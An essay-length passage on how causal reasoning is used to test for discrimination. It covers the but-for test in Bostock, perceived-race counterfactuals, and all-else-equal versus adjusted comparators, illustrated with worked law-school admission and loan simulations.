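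This last point is right. Jonker's film director, who considers race when casting a historical figure, shows that race can affect a decision without making it discriminatory. But race may still have to affect a decision for it to be direct discrimination. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) make only the weaker claim that a person suffers direct racial discrimination *only if* her race caused her worse treatment.

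The argument about the identical person is less convincing. If an officer finds a hoodie threatening on a Black man and ordinary on a white one, the hoodie does mean different things in the two cases, but that difference is one way race affects the officer's decision, and a tester would want to include it. Kohler-Hausmann can fairly reply that the tester has then measured the effect of a set of social meanings, not of an isolated trait. That is a reason to describe the result more carefully, but it doesn't show that the comparison is impossible.

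### Sex in a causal diagram

Computer scientists often make the comparison with a structural causal model, a set of equations that state which variables cause which. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss the best-known example, a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. Within departments the gap vanished, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Pearl draws a diagram in which sex affects admission both directly and through the applicant's choice of department. With *S* for sex, *D* for department and *A* for admission, the equations are

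*D* = *f*(*S*)

*A* = *g*(*S*, *D*).

To calculate the direct effect of sex in the mathematics department, the tester sets *D* to mathematics for everyone and then compares the two settings of *S*:

P(admitted | do(*S* = female), do(*D* = mathematics)) − P(admitted | do(*S* = male), do(*D* = mathematics)).

The word "do" means that the tester sets the value instead of observing it. Pearl interprets the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination. The calculation assumes modularity, which means that each arrow in the diagram stands for a separate mechanism that the tester can change without disturbing the others.

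Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this presupposes "sex-on-its-own", a bodily trait that exists first and then produces social effects. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what makes sex a social category. Suppose people in some society expect women to prefer literature to mathematics. If that expectation is part of what it means to be a woman there, a tester who cuts the link between sex and department is no longer studying sex as it exists in that society. They would rather diagram the features that make up a category and ask how its meaning would change if those features changed.

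They argue well against the view that the direct effect covers everything discriminatory about Berkeley's admissions. The direct effect leaves out why women chose the crowded departments and whether the university should have offered more places in them. But their own explanation shows that the calculation can make sense without sex-on-its-own. They ask the reader to imagine that every applicant must write "male" on the application form, and then that every applicant must write "female". This changes what the committee reads without changing any applicant's sex.

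### Which woman to imagine

In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court considered three cases together, including Zarda's, and asked whether a ban on discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender employees. Pamela Karlan, who argued for two of the employees, described a man and a woman who each tell their employer that they married Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a couple of days off to celebrate. The other side replied that the man should be compared with a woman in a same-sex relationship, because sex and sexual orientation are different traits.

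Suppose the employer fires everyone who has a partner of the same sex:

| Employee | Male partner | Female partner |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fired | Keeps job |
| Woman | Keeps job | Fired |

Karlan compared a man who has a male partner with a woman who has a male partner, and found that the outcome changes. The employers compared him with a woman who has a female partner, for whom the outcome is the same. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion used Karlan's comparison and found discrimination. *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, 2022) interprets Justice Alito's dissent as disagreeing with the majority about which alternatives were relevant.

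The majority said that the but-for test directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Karlan's comparison seems to follow that instruction better, because it changes only the employee's sex, while the employers' comparison also changes the partner's. But the number of changes depends on how the court describes the facts. If the relevant fact is that the employee has a partner of the same sex, rather than a male partner, Karlan's comparison changes that fact and the employers' comparison doesn't.

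Dembroff and colleagues argue that the idea of causation favours neither description. The employers chose theirs because they thought they were entitled to fire people who defied expectations about whom men and women should love. The employees thought the law protected them from that. Dembroff and colleagues call the but-for test "an expression of one's normative priors".

The employers' side also raised the example of an employer who punishes a man for using the women's shower. A woman who used the same shower would not have been punished, so Karlan's kind of comparison makes sex a but-for cause of the punishment. The employers said the right comparator was a woman who used the men's shower. Someone who wants to protect gay employees and also allow separate showers can't get both results from a comparison that changes only the employee's sex. They could argue that separate showers leave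 neither sex worse off, but that requires a further judgement about what counts as a disadvantage.

#### Harassment

The choice of what to hold fixed can also decide a case of sexual harassment. Suppose a straight male boss fires a woman because she refused to sleep with him. If the tester holds his sexual orientation fixed, he would not have propositioned a man, so her sex made the difference. If the tester instead imagines him attracted to the male version of the employee, he would have fired the man for refusing too, and her sex seems irrelevant. Someone who already regards harassment as sex discrimination will find the first comparison natural, while someone who sees it as a private quarrel may prefer the second.

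The argument from this case is that the test is circular. A court uses the test to find out whether the boss discriminated, but must already have a view on that to choose the comparison. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann make the same objection to the but-for test in general. They give the example of dropping a glass. If you hadn't dropped it, you might have held on to it or thrown it at the wall. People usually know which alternative a speaker has in mind in conversation, but they often disagree in discrimination cases. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann think a court can't choose without a theory of how the employer should have behaved.

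The harassment case is less circular than it looks, because there is a non-moral reason to hold the boss's orientation fixed. The question is how this boss responded to her sex, and a boss with different attractions would be a different decision-maker in the most important respect. But if the boss is bisexual and would have treated a man the same way, the test would detect no sex discrimination, even if he had relied on the idea that women in his office should be available to him.

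The circularity would go deeper if causation itself depended on norms. Experiments suggest that people are more likely to call something a cause when it breaks a norm, and some philosophers take this as support for a normative account of causation. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, argues that a non-normative account is better supported. If that is right, a court's moral views may influence which question it asks, but they don't determine the answer once it has specified who changes and what stays the same.

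### Judging the policy first

Hu's *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* explains why lawyers are attracted to empirical frameworks that avoid moral disputes. Courts have to decide cases, and people who will never agree on the moral question may agree on a simplified factual one. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann think courts wrongly replaced the moral question with a factual one when they borrowed the but-for test from accident law, because they left out the part that makes the test work there.

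If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the pedestrian would have escaped injury if the driver had driven carefully. It doesn't ask what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home, because he had no duty to do so. The duty determines which alternative the court considers. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann propose that in discrimination cases a court should first decide whether an action or policy was discriminatory, and only then ask whether it caused the complainant's loss.

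This order would matter in Clara's case if U's rule required fifteen papers but the committee accepted fourteen from men. With twelve papers, Clara would have failed even if she were a man, so the usual test finds no discrimination. Under the proposed approach, a court could hold that the committee's practice was discriminatory but was not the reason she was denied tenure. A woman with fourteen papers could win, because the committee would have accepted that number from a man.

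Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann suggest deciding whether a policy is discriminatory by asking whether it acted on or reinforced a group's lower social position or harmful social meanings, such as stereotypes of women. With Sugarman, they call this kind of reasoning social explanation. In "The Man", Taylor Swift sings about how differently people would judge her success if she were a man. On their reading, she would get the extra respect because of the expectations people attach to men, not because of a male body.

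In *Discrimination Without Traits*, Popescu-Sarry (2023) builds a similar idea into her definition of "because". The best explanation of why someone became a victim must be that the discriminator perceived them as occupying a distinct social position. She stresses that almost any trait can come to mark such a position. In early modern France and Spain, people treated the Cagots as an inferior caste, barred them from certain professions and gave them a separate church entrance. One doctor who inspected them recorded that their ears had no lobes. A position can also include people who lack the trait, such as the relatives of disabled people, so her account covers discrimination by association without special rules.

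Social explanation gives a better account of what was wrong with firing the man who married Bill, but it still relies on causal claims. Showing that norms about marriage explain the dismissal requires evidence that the employer would have acted differently without those norms, and his treatment of the woman who married Bill is good evidence. Mossé and colleagues therefore distinguish the causal claim that a person's membership of a group explains the treatment from the causal claim that the norms which make up the group explain it. Dembroff and colleagues accept that a social explanation can't show by itself that an outcome was wrongful. Their approach needs a moral theory, as the but-for test does, but it makes that need harder to overlook.

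### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

The most popular reply to Kohler-Hausmann's kind of objection leaves the complainant's race alone. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause under study should be the decision-maker's perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant view in the causal inference literature and illustrate it with prosecutors who decide from a file whether to charge someone. For each file, the effect is

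*Y*(perceived as Black, *X* = *x*) − *Y*(perceived as white, *X* = *x*).

*Y* is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not, and *X* stands for everything else about the person and the case. Researchers average this difference over many cases.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to imagine the same person with a different life history. It also covers cases where the discriminator is wrong about the trait. If a landlord turns away a white tenant because he thinks she is Black, her actual race can't explain the refusal, but his belief can. The proposal therefore fits well with the motivational reading of "because of", which also allows for such mistakes.

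It also casts doubt on a ruling that Kohler-Hausmann describes. The US Department of Justice sued the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, over his office's treatment of Hispanic people. An expert, Lamberth, had two observers sit in parked cars, count the drivers who broke traffic laws and note which of them looked Hispanic. Judge Schroeder excluded the study because the observers had no stated standard for who looked Hispanic, and in 2015 he ruled against the department. But a deputy deciding whether to stop a car often has only the driver's appearance to go on. If perceived ethnicity is the cause under study, the observers' impressions may have been more relevant than the drivers' ancestry, though Lamberth should still have checked whether other observers would agree.

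Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply by asking what a prosecutor perceives when she perceives someone as Black. They discuss a passage by Grossman, Nyarko and Goel about studies that try to separate the effect of race from the effects of criminal record and socioeconomic status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it implausible that seeing someone as Black involves no beliefs about that person's record or status. If it does involve such beliefs and the researcher removes their effect from the estimate, he is measuring only part of the effect of perceiving race, presumably the part he thinks it would be discriminatory to act on. He needs a moral argument for that choice, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that such studies rarely give one.

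This is a strong objection to the claim that discrimination is, by definition, the effect of perceived race, but it still allows a more modest use of the method. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves say that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided. A legislature could reasonably forbid prosecutors from charging a Black arrestee whom they would have released if he had been white with the same record. Researchers could test whether prosecutors obey that law, provided they didn't claim to have measured every way in which race affects charging.

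### Race as a bundle of parts

Sen and Wasow (2016) proposed that race is a bundle of components, which researchers can study one at a time. They might change only the name on a form, or only the neighbourhood, and see whether decisions change. This makes each experiment easier to define, but the effect of a name is not obviously the effect of race. Mossé and colleagues add that the components affect one another's meaning. For example, an employer who learns that an applicant called Jamal is white will also reinterpret his name and his education at Howard University, a historically Black institution.

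Mossé and colleagues think both sides assume unnecessarily that race and its components must appear together in a single causal model. They compare race to colour. Suppose a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson disc. It pecks because the disc is crimson, and also because the disc is red. Both explanations can be true because crimson is a way of being red. Redness can still be a cause even though nobody could change the disc from red to blue while leaving it crimson.

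They relate the two levels with an alignment, a rule that assigns each detailed value to a general one. For example, it assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the detailed colour and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the general colour. For race, the detailed level might include names. If exchanging any typically Black name for any typically white one had about the same effect on employers, we could reasonably describe that as an effect of race. If one name accounted for the whole difference, perhaps because employers associated it with poverty, the general description would be misleading.

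This seems to answer the claim that causal models can't represent a socially constructed category, but it leaves open what belongs in the alignment. A prosecutor who is harsher on people from a poor, largely Black neighbourhood is responding to race if living there counts as part of being Black, and to something else if it doesn't. Mossé and colleagues accept that this takes a moral judgement, and say that their framework makes the judgement explicit and so open to challenge. Álvarez and Ruggieri defend causal models for a similar reason, and offer the adjusted comparator as a response to Kohler-Hausmann. An explicit assumption is easier to challenge than a hidden one, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that people without technical training find these methods hard to understand, let alone criticise. The side without an expert may therefore be unable to challenge the assumptions.

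### Letting other traits change with race

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, defends causal inference by giving up the requirement that everything else stay the same. Writing *v* for a person's other traits, Leavitt defines an effect of race on a decision as

*y*(Black, *v*) − *y*(white, *v*′).

If *v* and *v*′ are the same, this is the all-else-equal effect. If they differ in the way that the traits of Black and white people differ in society, it is what Leavitt calls the within-race effect. Intermediate effects hold some traits fixed and let others vary.

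A prosecutor's files show how far apart the results can be. Invented figures for the chance that she files charges might look like this:

| Place of arrest | Black arrestee | White arrestee |
|---|---|---|
| Brownsville, a poor and largely Black area | 60% | 60% |
| Upper East Side, a rich and largely white area | 40% | 40% |

In each place she treats Black and white arrestees alike, so the all-else-equal effect is zero. Suppose that 80 per cent of Black arrestees and 20 per cent of white arrestees come from Brownsville, and the rest from the Upper East Side. The average chance is then 56 per cent for Black arrestees and 44 per cent for white arrestees, so the within-race effect is 12 percentage points.

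Leavitt argues that both numbers are causal effects and that researchers can estimate both from the same randomised experiment. This also answers Kohler-Hausmann's point about the missing identical person. People usually assign others to a race by actual or presumed descent, so a white man arrested in Brownsville is still white even if he surprises the prosecutor, and a file describing him is, in Leavitt's words, "atypical, not ill-defined".

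The choice between the two effects has changed the result of at least one study. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning by Zárate and colleagues (2024) to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive and statistically significant.

A study of French employers raises the same issue. Adida and colleagues kept the applicant's Senegalese origin fixed and varied the religion suggested by the CV. Fewer employers responded positively to the apparent Muslim. The design separates religion from origin, but the French debate is mostly about Muslims whose families came from North Africa and Christians of European descent, and the experiment included neither group.

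Leavitt shows that Kohler-Hausmann and many of her opponents were wrong to assume that a causal effect of race must hold all else equal. But the defence also supports much of what the critics say about the need for judgement. The prosecutor in the invented example responds to the place of arrest and treats any two people arrested in the same place alike. Calling this racial discrimination requires an argument that the place of arrest should not count, or that her reliance on it harms Black people without sufficient justification. The second argument would make it look like indirect discrimination. Leavitt accepts that statistics can't determine which effect is the relevant one, and leaves open how a moral theory might do so.

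### When the choice matters

In many cases the choice makes no difference. In one of the Court's examples in *Bostock*, an employer refuses to hire a qualified woman as a mechanic but would have hired a qualified man. If he won't have a woman in the workshop, it hardly matters whether the imagined man shares her school, neighbourhood and hobbies or has ones more typical of men. The objections matter more when an employer penalises something whose meaning depends on the employee's sex, such as having a husband, or relies on something that varies between groups, such as an address or a list of publications.

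Clara's case raises an easy question and a hard one. To find out whether the committee held her sex against her, a tester could ask how it would have treated the same file with a man's name on it. Greiner and Rubin's approach suits this question well because it is about perception. Changing the name can't address her complaint about motherhood, because the committee would still read a list of twelve papers. For that complaint, the tester has to imagine a change years before the committee met and estimate how many papers a man with an otherwise similar career would have published by the time of the meeting.

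## Choosing the comparator: all else equal, or adjusted for the effects of group membership

Two men could serve as Clara's comparator. Mike has published twelve papers, as Clara has, and U refused them both tenure. Vincent has published eighteen, and U recently gave him tenure. If the tribunal compares Clara with Mike, her claim fails, because a man with the same record fared no better. But suppose that Clara published six fewer papers because of motherhood. Álvarez and Ruggieri suggest that she could then compare herself with Vincent, whose record is the one she would otherwise have had. They say that the tester has to choose and that the choice can decide the case, but they don't claim that either man is the correct choice.

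The example's assumption of six papers can be roughly checked against the ten-year gaps that Morgan and colleagues measured. If Clara fitted the pattern for academics who became parents before 2000, a father with an otherwise similar career would have about 15 to 20 papers. If she fitted the pattern for later parents, he would have about 11 to 16. Vincent's eighteen papers fit the older pattern but not the more recent one. If U applied its rule consistently, the two men's cases show that its minimum is above twelve papers and no higher than eighteen, but not whether a man with fifteen would have got tenure.

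The tester also has to say which effects of group membership the comparator has not experienced. Sex is the protected attribute, but Clara wrote fewer papers because of motherhood. A man without children, a father who did half the child care and a father who did very little might all have different records. Vincent represents Clara as she would have been if nobody had expected her to be the main carer in her household. A childless woman in the same department would have lost no papers to motherhood, so she would need a different argument to compare herself with him.

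### Two definitions of similarity

Mike is an all-else-equal comparator, which Álvarez and Ruggieri call by the Latin name *ceteris paribus*. Vincent is an adjusted comparator, or *mutatis mutandis*. Let *a*₁ be the complainant's protected attribute and *x*₁ her other characteristics, and let *a*₂ and *x*₂ be the comparator's. An all-else-equal comparator has to meet the condition of the standard test:

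*d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ *ε* and *a*₁ ≠ *a*₂.

The similarity measure *d* takes no account of the protected attribute. If it counts only papers, Mike's distance from Clara is 0 and Vincent's is 6. An adjusted comparator has to satisfy

*d̃*((*x*₁, *a*₁), (*x*₂, *a*₂)) ≤ *ε* and *a*₁ ≠ *a*₂.

The new measure, *d̃*, also uses the protected attribute, so it can treat a woman with twelve papers and a man with eighteen as similar. Álvarez and Ruggieri prefer to build it in two steps. A procedure, *g*, converts the complainant's record into the one she would have had as a member of the other group, and the tester then uses the original measure to look for someone close to the converted record:

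*d*(*g*(*x*₁, *a*₁), *x*₂) ≤ *ε*.

For Clara, *g* adds six papers. Vincent is now at distance 0 and Mike at distance 6.

The two definitions pick out the same people when the protected attribute and the other characteristics are statistically independent, because *g* then has nothing to change. Álvarez and Ruggieri think orchestra auditions come close to this. A committee listening from behind a screen judges only the sound, which should have nothing to do with the player's sex, so a man who plays equally well is a suitable comparator. They add that it can reasonably be argued that the instruments themselves favour men. In job applications, however, an employer who removes the names from CVs can still see the applicants' schools and hobbies, which may depend on their race. Álvarez and Ruggieri think the adjusted comparator may suit such cases better, though they consider the all-else-equal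 comparator useful for finding direct discrimination.

The comparators may lead to the same result even when their records differ. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) imagine a woman who applies for a loan with a salary of $35,000 and a bank balance of about $7,000. Her adjusted comparator is a man with a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The bank in their simulation approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. The man's total is about $120,000, so the bank would refuse him as well.

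### Calculating what the record would have been

Many men have more papers than Clara, so she can't just pick one whom U promoted. She needs a procedure for determining that her comparator should have eighteen papers rather than fifteen or twenty-five. Álvarez and Ruggieri use a structural causal model whose equations each include a term for everything the model leaves out.

Their main example uses data on applicants to American law schools. The model, which they take from earlier work by Kusner and colleagues, assumes that race and sex affect an applicant's undergraduate grade average and score on the law school admission test. With *R* = 1 for a non-white applicant and *S* = 1 for a woman, the estimated equations are

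grade average = 3.21 − 0.22*R* + 0.13*S* + *U*₁

test score = 37.8 − 4.64*R* − 0.61*S* + *U*₂.

Álvarez and Ruggieri estimated the numbers by linear regression. *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's marks, such as ability, effort and luck. Suppose a non-white man has a grade average of 3.6 and a test score of 43. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction uses his actual marks to work out his personal terms. He did better than the model predicts for a non-white man, by 0.61 in grades and 9.84 in the test, so those are his values of *U*₁ and *U*₂.
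2. Action changes *R* from 1 to 0 and leaves everything else in the model alone.
3. Prediction runs the equations again with his personal terms. His grade average becomes 3.21 + 0.61 = 3.82, and his test score becomes 37.8 + 9.84 = 47.64.

The simulated law school admits anyone for whom

0.6 × grade average + 0.4 × test score > 20.8.

The applicant's actual marks give him a score of 19.36, so the school rejects him. It also rejects a white man with identical marks, his all-else-equal comparator. The applicant's adjusted marks give a score of 21.35, and the school would admit a white man who had them.

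Nearly all of the difference comes from the test. Grades have the larger weight in the formula, but the test has a much longer scale, so the adjustment to his test score adds 1.86 points and the adjustment to his grades adds only 0.13. The adjustment for sex is much smaller, and its two parts partly cancel. Women in the data tend to have higher grades and slightly lower test scores than men of the same race. A woman's adjusted comparator is therefore a man whose grade average is 0.13 lower than hers and whose test score is 0.61 higher. Together these changes raise the admission score by only 0.17.

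The equations can also produce impossible scores. The test has a maximum of 48, but a non-white applicant who scored 45 would have an adjusted score of 49.64. A tester looking for similar white applicants would then find those with scores closest to 49.64.

### Applying both comparators to the same applicants

Álvarez and Ruggieri tried both comparators on the records of 21,790 real law school applicants, of whom 43.8 per cent were women and 16.1 per cent were non-white. They generated the admission decisions themselves by applying the formula above to every applicant, with a cut-off of 20.8 based on the median marks of people entering Yale's law school. The formula admitted 505 applicants.

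They used the all-else-equal comparator in a method called situation testing. For each non-white applicant, the method finds the *k* non-white applicants and the *k* white applicants with the most similar marks. If the school rejected a larger share of the non-white group, the applicant counts as a possible case of discrimination. Counterfactual situation testing uses the same non-white group but chooses the white applicants by their similarity to the applicant's adjusted marks. The tests for sex discrimination compare women with men in the same way. These are the numbers of cases each method found:

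| Group size, *k* | Race, situation testing | Race, counterfactual situation testing | Sex, situation testing | Sex, counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 296 | 117 | 106 |
| 50 | 61 | 337 | 229 | 253 |
| 100 | 64 | 400 | 258 | 296 |
| 200 | 75 | 476 | 368 | 449 |
| 500 | 108 | 605 | 492 | 605 |

With groups of 50, adjusting for race raised the number of cases from 61 to 337, more than five times as many, though Álvarez and Ruggieri describe it as almost three times. Adjusting for sex raised the number only from 229 to 253, and with groups of 25 it reduced the number from 117 to 106. This is unsurprising because adjusting for sex changes the admission score so little. The search then selects slightly different men, who can include a few more successful applicants or a few more unsuccessful ones.

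#### Why the unadjusted method found any cases

The simulated school doesn't consider race or sex, so two applicants with identical marks always get the same decision. Situation testing with groups of 50 still found 61 cases of discrimination by race, but only because the applicants in the groups were similar rather than identical.

This is partly because the published percentages imply that the school admitted about 470 white applicants and only about 35 non-white ones. Any group of 50 non-white applicants must therefore include at least 15 whom the school rejected, while a group of 50 white applicants with high marks could consist entirely of people it admitted. The method would then show a difference in rejection rates, although the school had applied the same rule to everyone. It makes this comparison for every non-white applicant, including those the school admitted, so it can count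 a successful applicant as a possible victim of discrimination.

The similarity measure adds to the problem. It divides each difference in marks by that mark's range and averages the results, so grades and test scores count equally, but the admission rule is far more sensitive to the test. If both scales started at zero, a quarter of the grade scale would be worth 0.6 points under the rule, and a quarter of the test scale would be worth 4.8. Two applicants can therefore be equally close to a third by this measure and have very different chances of admission.

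The simulated loan data show how small the differences between groups can be. Among cases that both methods found with groups of 15, the women earned an average of $94,372 and the men whom situation testing matched to them earned $96,182. Their average bank balances differed by about $250. Many of these applicants were close to the bank's cut-off, so even with such small differences, the bank rejected 59 per cent of the women and 15 per cent of the men.

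Larger groups make the matches worse. Alvarez and Ruggieri point out that as the groups grow to include everyone, the result approaches the overall difference in rejection rates. Since the methods count any difference above zero as a case, every non-white applicant would eventually become one. If the tester required exact matches, situation testing would find no cases. Its positive results reflect unequal marks and imprecise matching, so they would be poor evidence that the school had treated equally qualified applicants differently.

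#### What the adjusted method adds

Some of the cases that counterfactual situation testing finds also depend on the choice of neighbours. A more direct method compares the school's actual decision on each applicant with the one it would make on the adjusted marks. Using this method, Alvarez and Ruggieri found 231 non-white applicants and 56 women whose rejection would become an admission. So at least 106 of the 337 cases that situation testing found by race, and at least 197 of the 253 by sex, involve people whose own result would not have changed from rejection to admission.

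The researchers defend the larger numbers by arguing that a single pair may be unrepresentative. A bank might reject both a woman and her adjusted comparator but accept most men with slightly better finances than his. They would count this as potential discrimination, even though the bank satisfies counterfactual fairness, which requires the same decision for a person and her adjusted self. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to find a pattern, but less convincing as a way of finding individual victims. In the loan data, the additional cases involved groups of women whose average finances were good enough for approval, so it isn't clear what many of the women at the centre of those groups had lost.

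The loan data show what the adjusted comparator can find when the causal model is correct, because the researchers created the disadvantage themselves. Their equations reduced women's salaries by $15,000 on average and also reduced their bank balances. With groups of 15, situation testing found 55 cases among 1,712 women, while counterfactual situation testing found 288, including all 55. In the cases only the second method found, the bank had rejected nearly all of the women and nearly all of the men with similar finances, but had accepted nearly all of the men with the finances the women would have had without the disadvantage.

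#### Adjusting for race and sex together

A non-white woman could ask what would have happened if she had been white, if she had been a man, or if she had not been a non-white woman. Alvarez and Ruggieri tried two approaches. The first tested for race and sex discrimination separately and counted only women who were identified as cases by both tests. With groups of 50, it found 20 such women. The second treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute and compared each woman with a pool of white women, white men and non-white men. It found 148 cases.

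The researchers see this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise discrimination against people at the intersection of two groups. They report that when a claim involves two grounds, EU law requires separate discrimination on each. The result shows how much that requirement can exclude, but it doesn't show that being a non-white woman caused a disadvantage beyond the effects of race and sex. With groups of 15, the women whom only the joint test identified had a rejection rate of 93 per cent on the test for race alone, against 23 per cent for white applicants. On the test for sex, the rates were 96 and 94 per cent. Most of these women could have brought a claim based on race, and failed the separate tests because the effect of sex was so small.

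### Preserving or changing existing inequalities

Using the adjusted comparator changes the size of the result and also means rejecting the existing distribution of marks, salaries or papers as a neutral starting point. Álvarez and Ruggieri connect this choice to the distinction between formal and substantive equality. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) applies that distinction to fairness metrics, which are numerical conditions that a decision system has to meet to count as fair.

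Wachter and colleagues call a metric bias preserving if a system that perfectly reproduces the outcomes in its data will always satisfy it, and bias transforming otherwise. Suppose that a university gave tenure to 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and then built a system that reproduced every one of those decisions. The system would satisfy equal opportunity, a bias preserving metric that compares how often the system correctly identifies successful people in each group, because it recommends all 60 men and all 30 women who got tenure. It would not satisfy demographic parity, a bias transforming metric that requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group, because it recommends 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women.

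Álvarez and Ruggieri reverse these two examples when they summarise the classification, calling demographic parity bias-preserving and equal opportunity bias-transforming. The definition and table in Wachter and colleagues' article clearly show the opposite, and *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reports the classification correctly. The name "equal opportunity" may have caused the error. Wachter and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the metric with the legal idea of equality of opportunity, which sounds much more ambitious.

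The mistake doesn't undermine the case for the adjusted comparator. Wachter and colleagues also classify counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with her adjusted self, as bias transforming. But the all-else-equal comparator isn't necessarily bias preserving. They classify Dwork and colleagues' requirement to treat similar people similarly as bias transforming too, because past decisions may have treated similar people differently. If U had promoted a man with eleven papers and refused Clara, an all-else-equal comparison could reveal the difference in treatment, while a system that copied U's decisions would repeat it.

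England's 2020 exam results show how an algorithm can preserve an inequality. When the pandemic prevented students from taking their final school exams, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to match grades to each school's past results. Strong students at schools with weak results could have their grades capped because of how earlier students had done. Wachter and colleagues ask whether the algorithm had failed or had worked as its designers intended. After a public outcry, officials raised students' grades to match their teachers' predictions, which removed the cap but did not address the unequal schooling behind the past results.

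Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, so they recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) similarly points out that treating everyone the same from now on doesn't guarantee substantive equality. But being bias transforming doesn't by itself make a metric appropriate. Weerts and colleagues observe that anyone who chooses demographic parity implicitly assumes that a person's claim to the benefit doesn't depend on the outcome recorded in the data. That assumption may be reasonable if the recorded outcome is a biased manager's opinion, but it is harder to accept if the outcome is whether someone repaid a loan. Wachter and colleagues warn that a lender who enforced equal approval rates without further thought might lend to people who couldn't repay, and so drive more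 members of a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy.

### Whose responsibility the disadvantage is

An institution might accept everything the adjusted comparator shows and still object that it did nothing wrong. U didn't decide how Clara and her partner would divide the child care, and the simulated law school had no influence on its applicants' earlier education. If either institution has to treat people as if those disadvantages had never occurred, it may seem to be held responsible for what others did.

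EU law already allows something close to this. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the employer had to justify its pension rule even though the employer hadn't caused more women than men to work part time. According to Wachter and colleagues, the legal scholars De Vos, Tobler and Fredman go further and argue that the ban on indirect discrimination implies a duty to take positive measures against inequality, whether or not the organisation was responsible for it. What such a duty would require is unsettled.

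Alvarez and Ruggieri add an argument based on effort. If women have to work harder than men to achieve the same record, a woman whose record equals a man's has made more effort, and comparing them without an adjustment gives her no credit for it. This supports Clara's use of Vincent as her comparator if tenure is a reward for what she managed to do in her circumstances. It has less force if U is asking how much research the department has received for its money, because the department does not have the six missing papers.

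The purpose of the decision therefore matters. A university may count papers because it regards them as a sign of how good a researcher someone is. If child care held back Clara's output for a few years, the adjusted number could be a better sign of what she can do than the actual one. But a bank that adjusted the income of the woman in the loan example would ignore a real risk, because she has to make her repayments from her $35,000 salary, not from the $50,796 she might have earned. For the law school, whether to adjust depends on whether a low test score shows only that an applicant had fewer opportunities, or also that he would struggle with the course.

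Adjusting one person's record can also seem unfair to others. Suppose Mike published only twelve papers because he spent several years caring for his father. If the model adjusts only for sex, it raises Clara's total to eighteen and leaves his at twelve. He could reasonably ask why U should allow for her caring work and not his. One reply is that discrimination law deals only with disadvantages attached to protected groups. That explains why he may have no claim based on his sex, but it doesn't show that he deserves tenure less than she does. U could avoid the problem by allowing for time spent on care, whoever provided it, without treating either of them as a different person.

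A defendant can also object, on more practical grounds, that once a tester assumes group membership has lowered people's marks, any rule that relies heavily on those marks is likely to produce cases of discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that testing for indirect discrimination in this way can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they reply that the outcome still depends on how the rule weighs each characteristic and how strongly the protected attribute affects it. The results by sex support this, since the direct method found only 56 women, out of more than 9,000, whose result would have changed.

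They also stress that the method provides only prima facie evidence. The bank in their example could argue that it has to consider income and savings, and might well persuade a court. Holding a decision-maker answerable in this sense means asking it to justify its rule, which demands much less than requiring it to give everyone the result their adjusted comparator would have received. The adjusted comparator is therefore easier to defend as a reason to ask for a justification than as a formula for deciding who gets tenure.

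### How far to trust the causal model

The figure of 4.64 test points is roughly the average difference between white and non-white applicants of the same sex. The regression can measure that difference, but concluding that race caused it requires assuming that nothing outside the model affects both race and marks. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this assumption "particularly deceitful" because it is difficult to test. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, urge more caution when a counterfactual changes a social category such as race or gender. The adjusted comparator avoids Kohler-Hausmann's objection to imagining people who are identical except for their race, but the tester has to say what else would have been different, and by how much.

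Applying one average to a whole group also hides differences within it. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) point out that members of the same group may face very different disadvantages depending on where they live and which institutions they deal with. People of different races in the same neighbourhood may face similar obstacles, such as pollution or poorly funded schools.

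This could affect the law school test. Suppose that growing up in a poor region lowers an applicant's score by ten points, whatever their race, and that 60 per cent of non-white applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants come from such regions. The average difference between the races is then four points. A model that includes race but not region will add four points to every non-white applicant's score. Non-white applicants from rich regions gain four points although they lost none, while those from poor regions get back only four of the ten they lost. White applicants from poor regions get nothing back. In a theoretical model of college admissions, Tang and colleagues found that measures based only on protected attributes can create new injustices of this kind.

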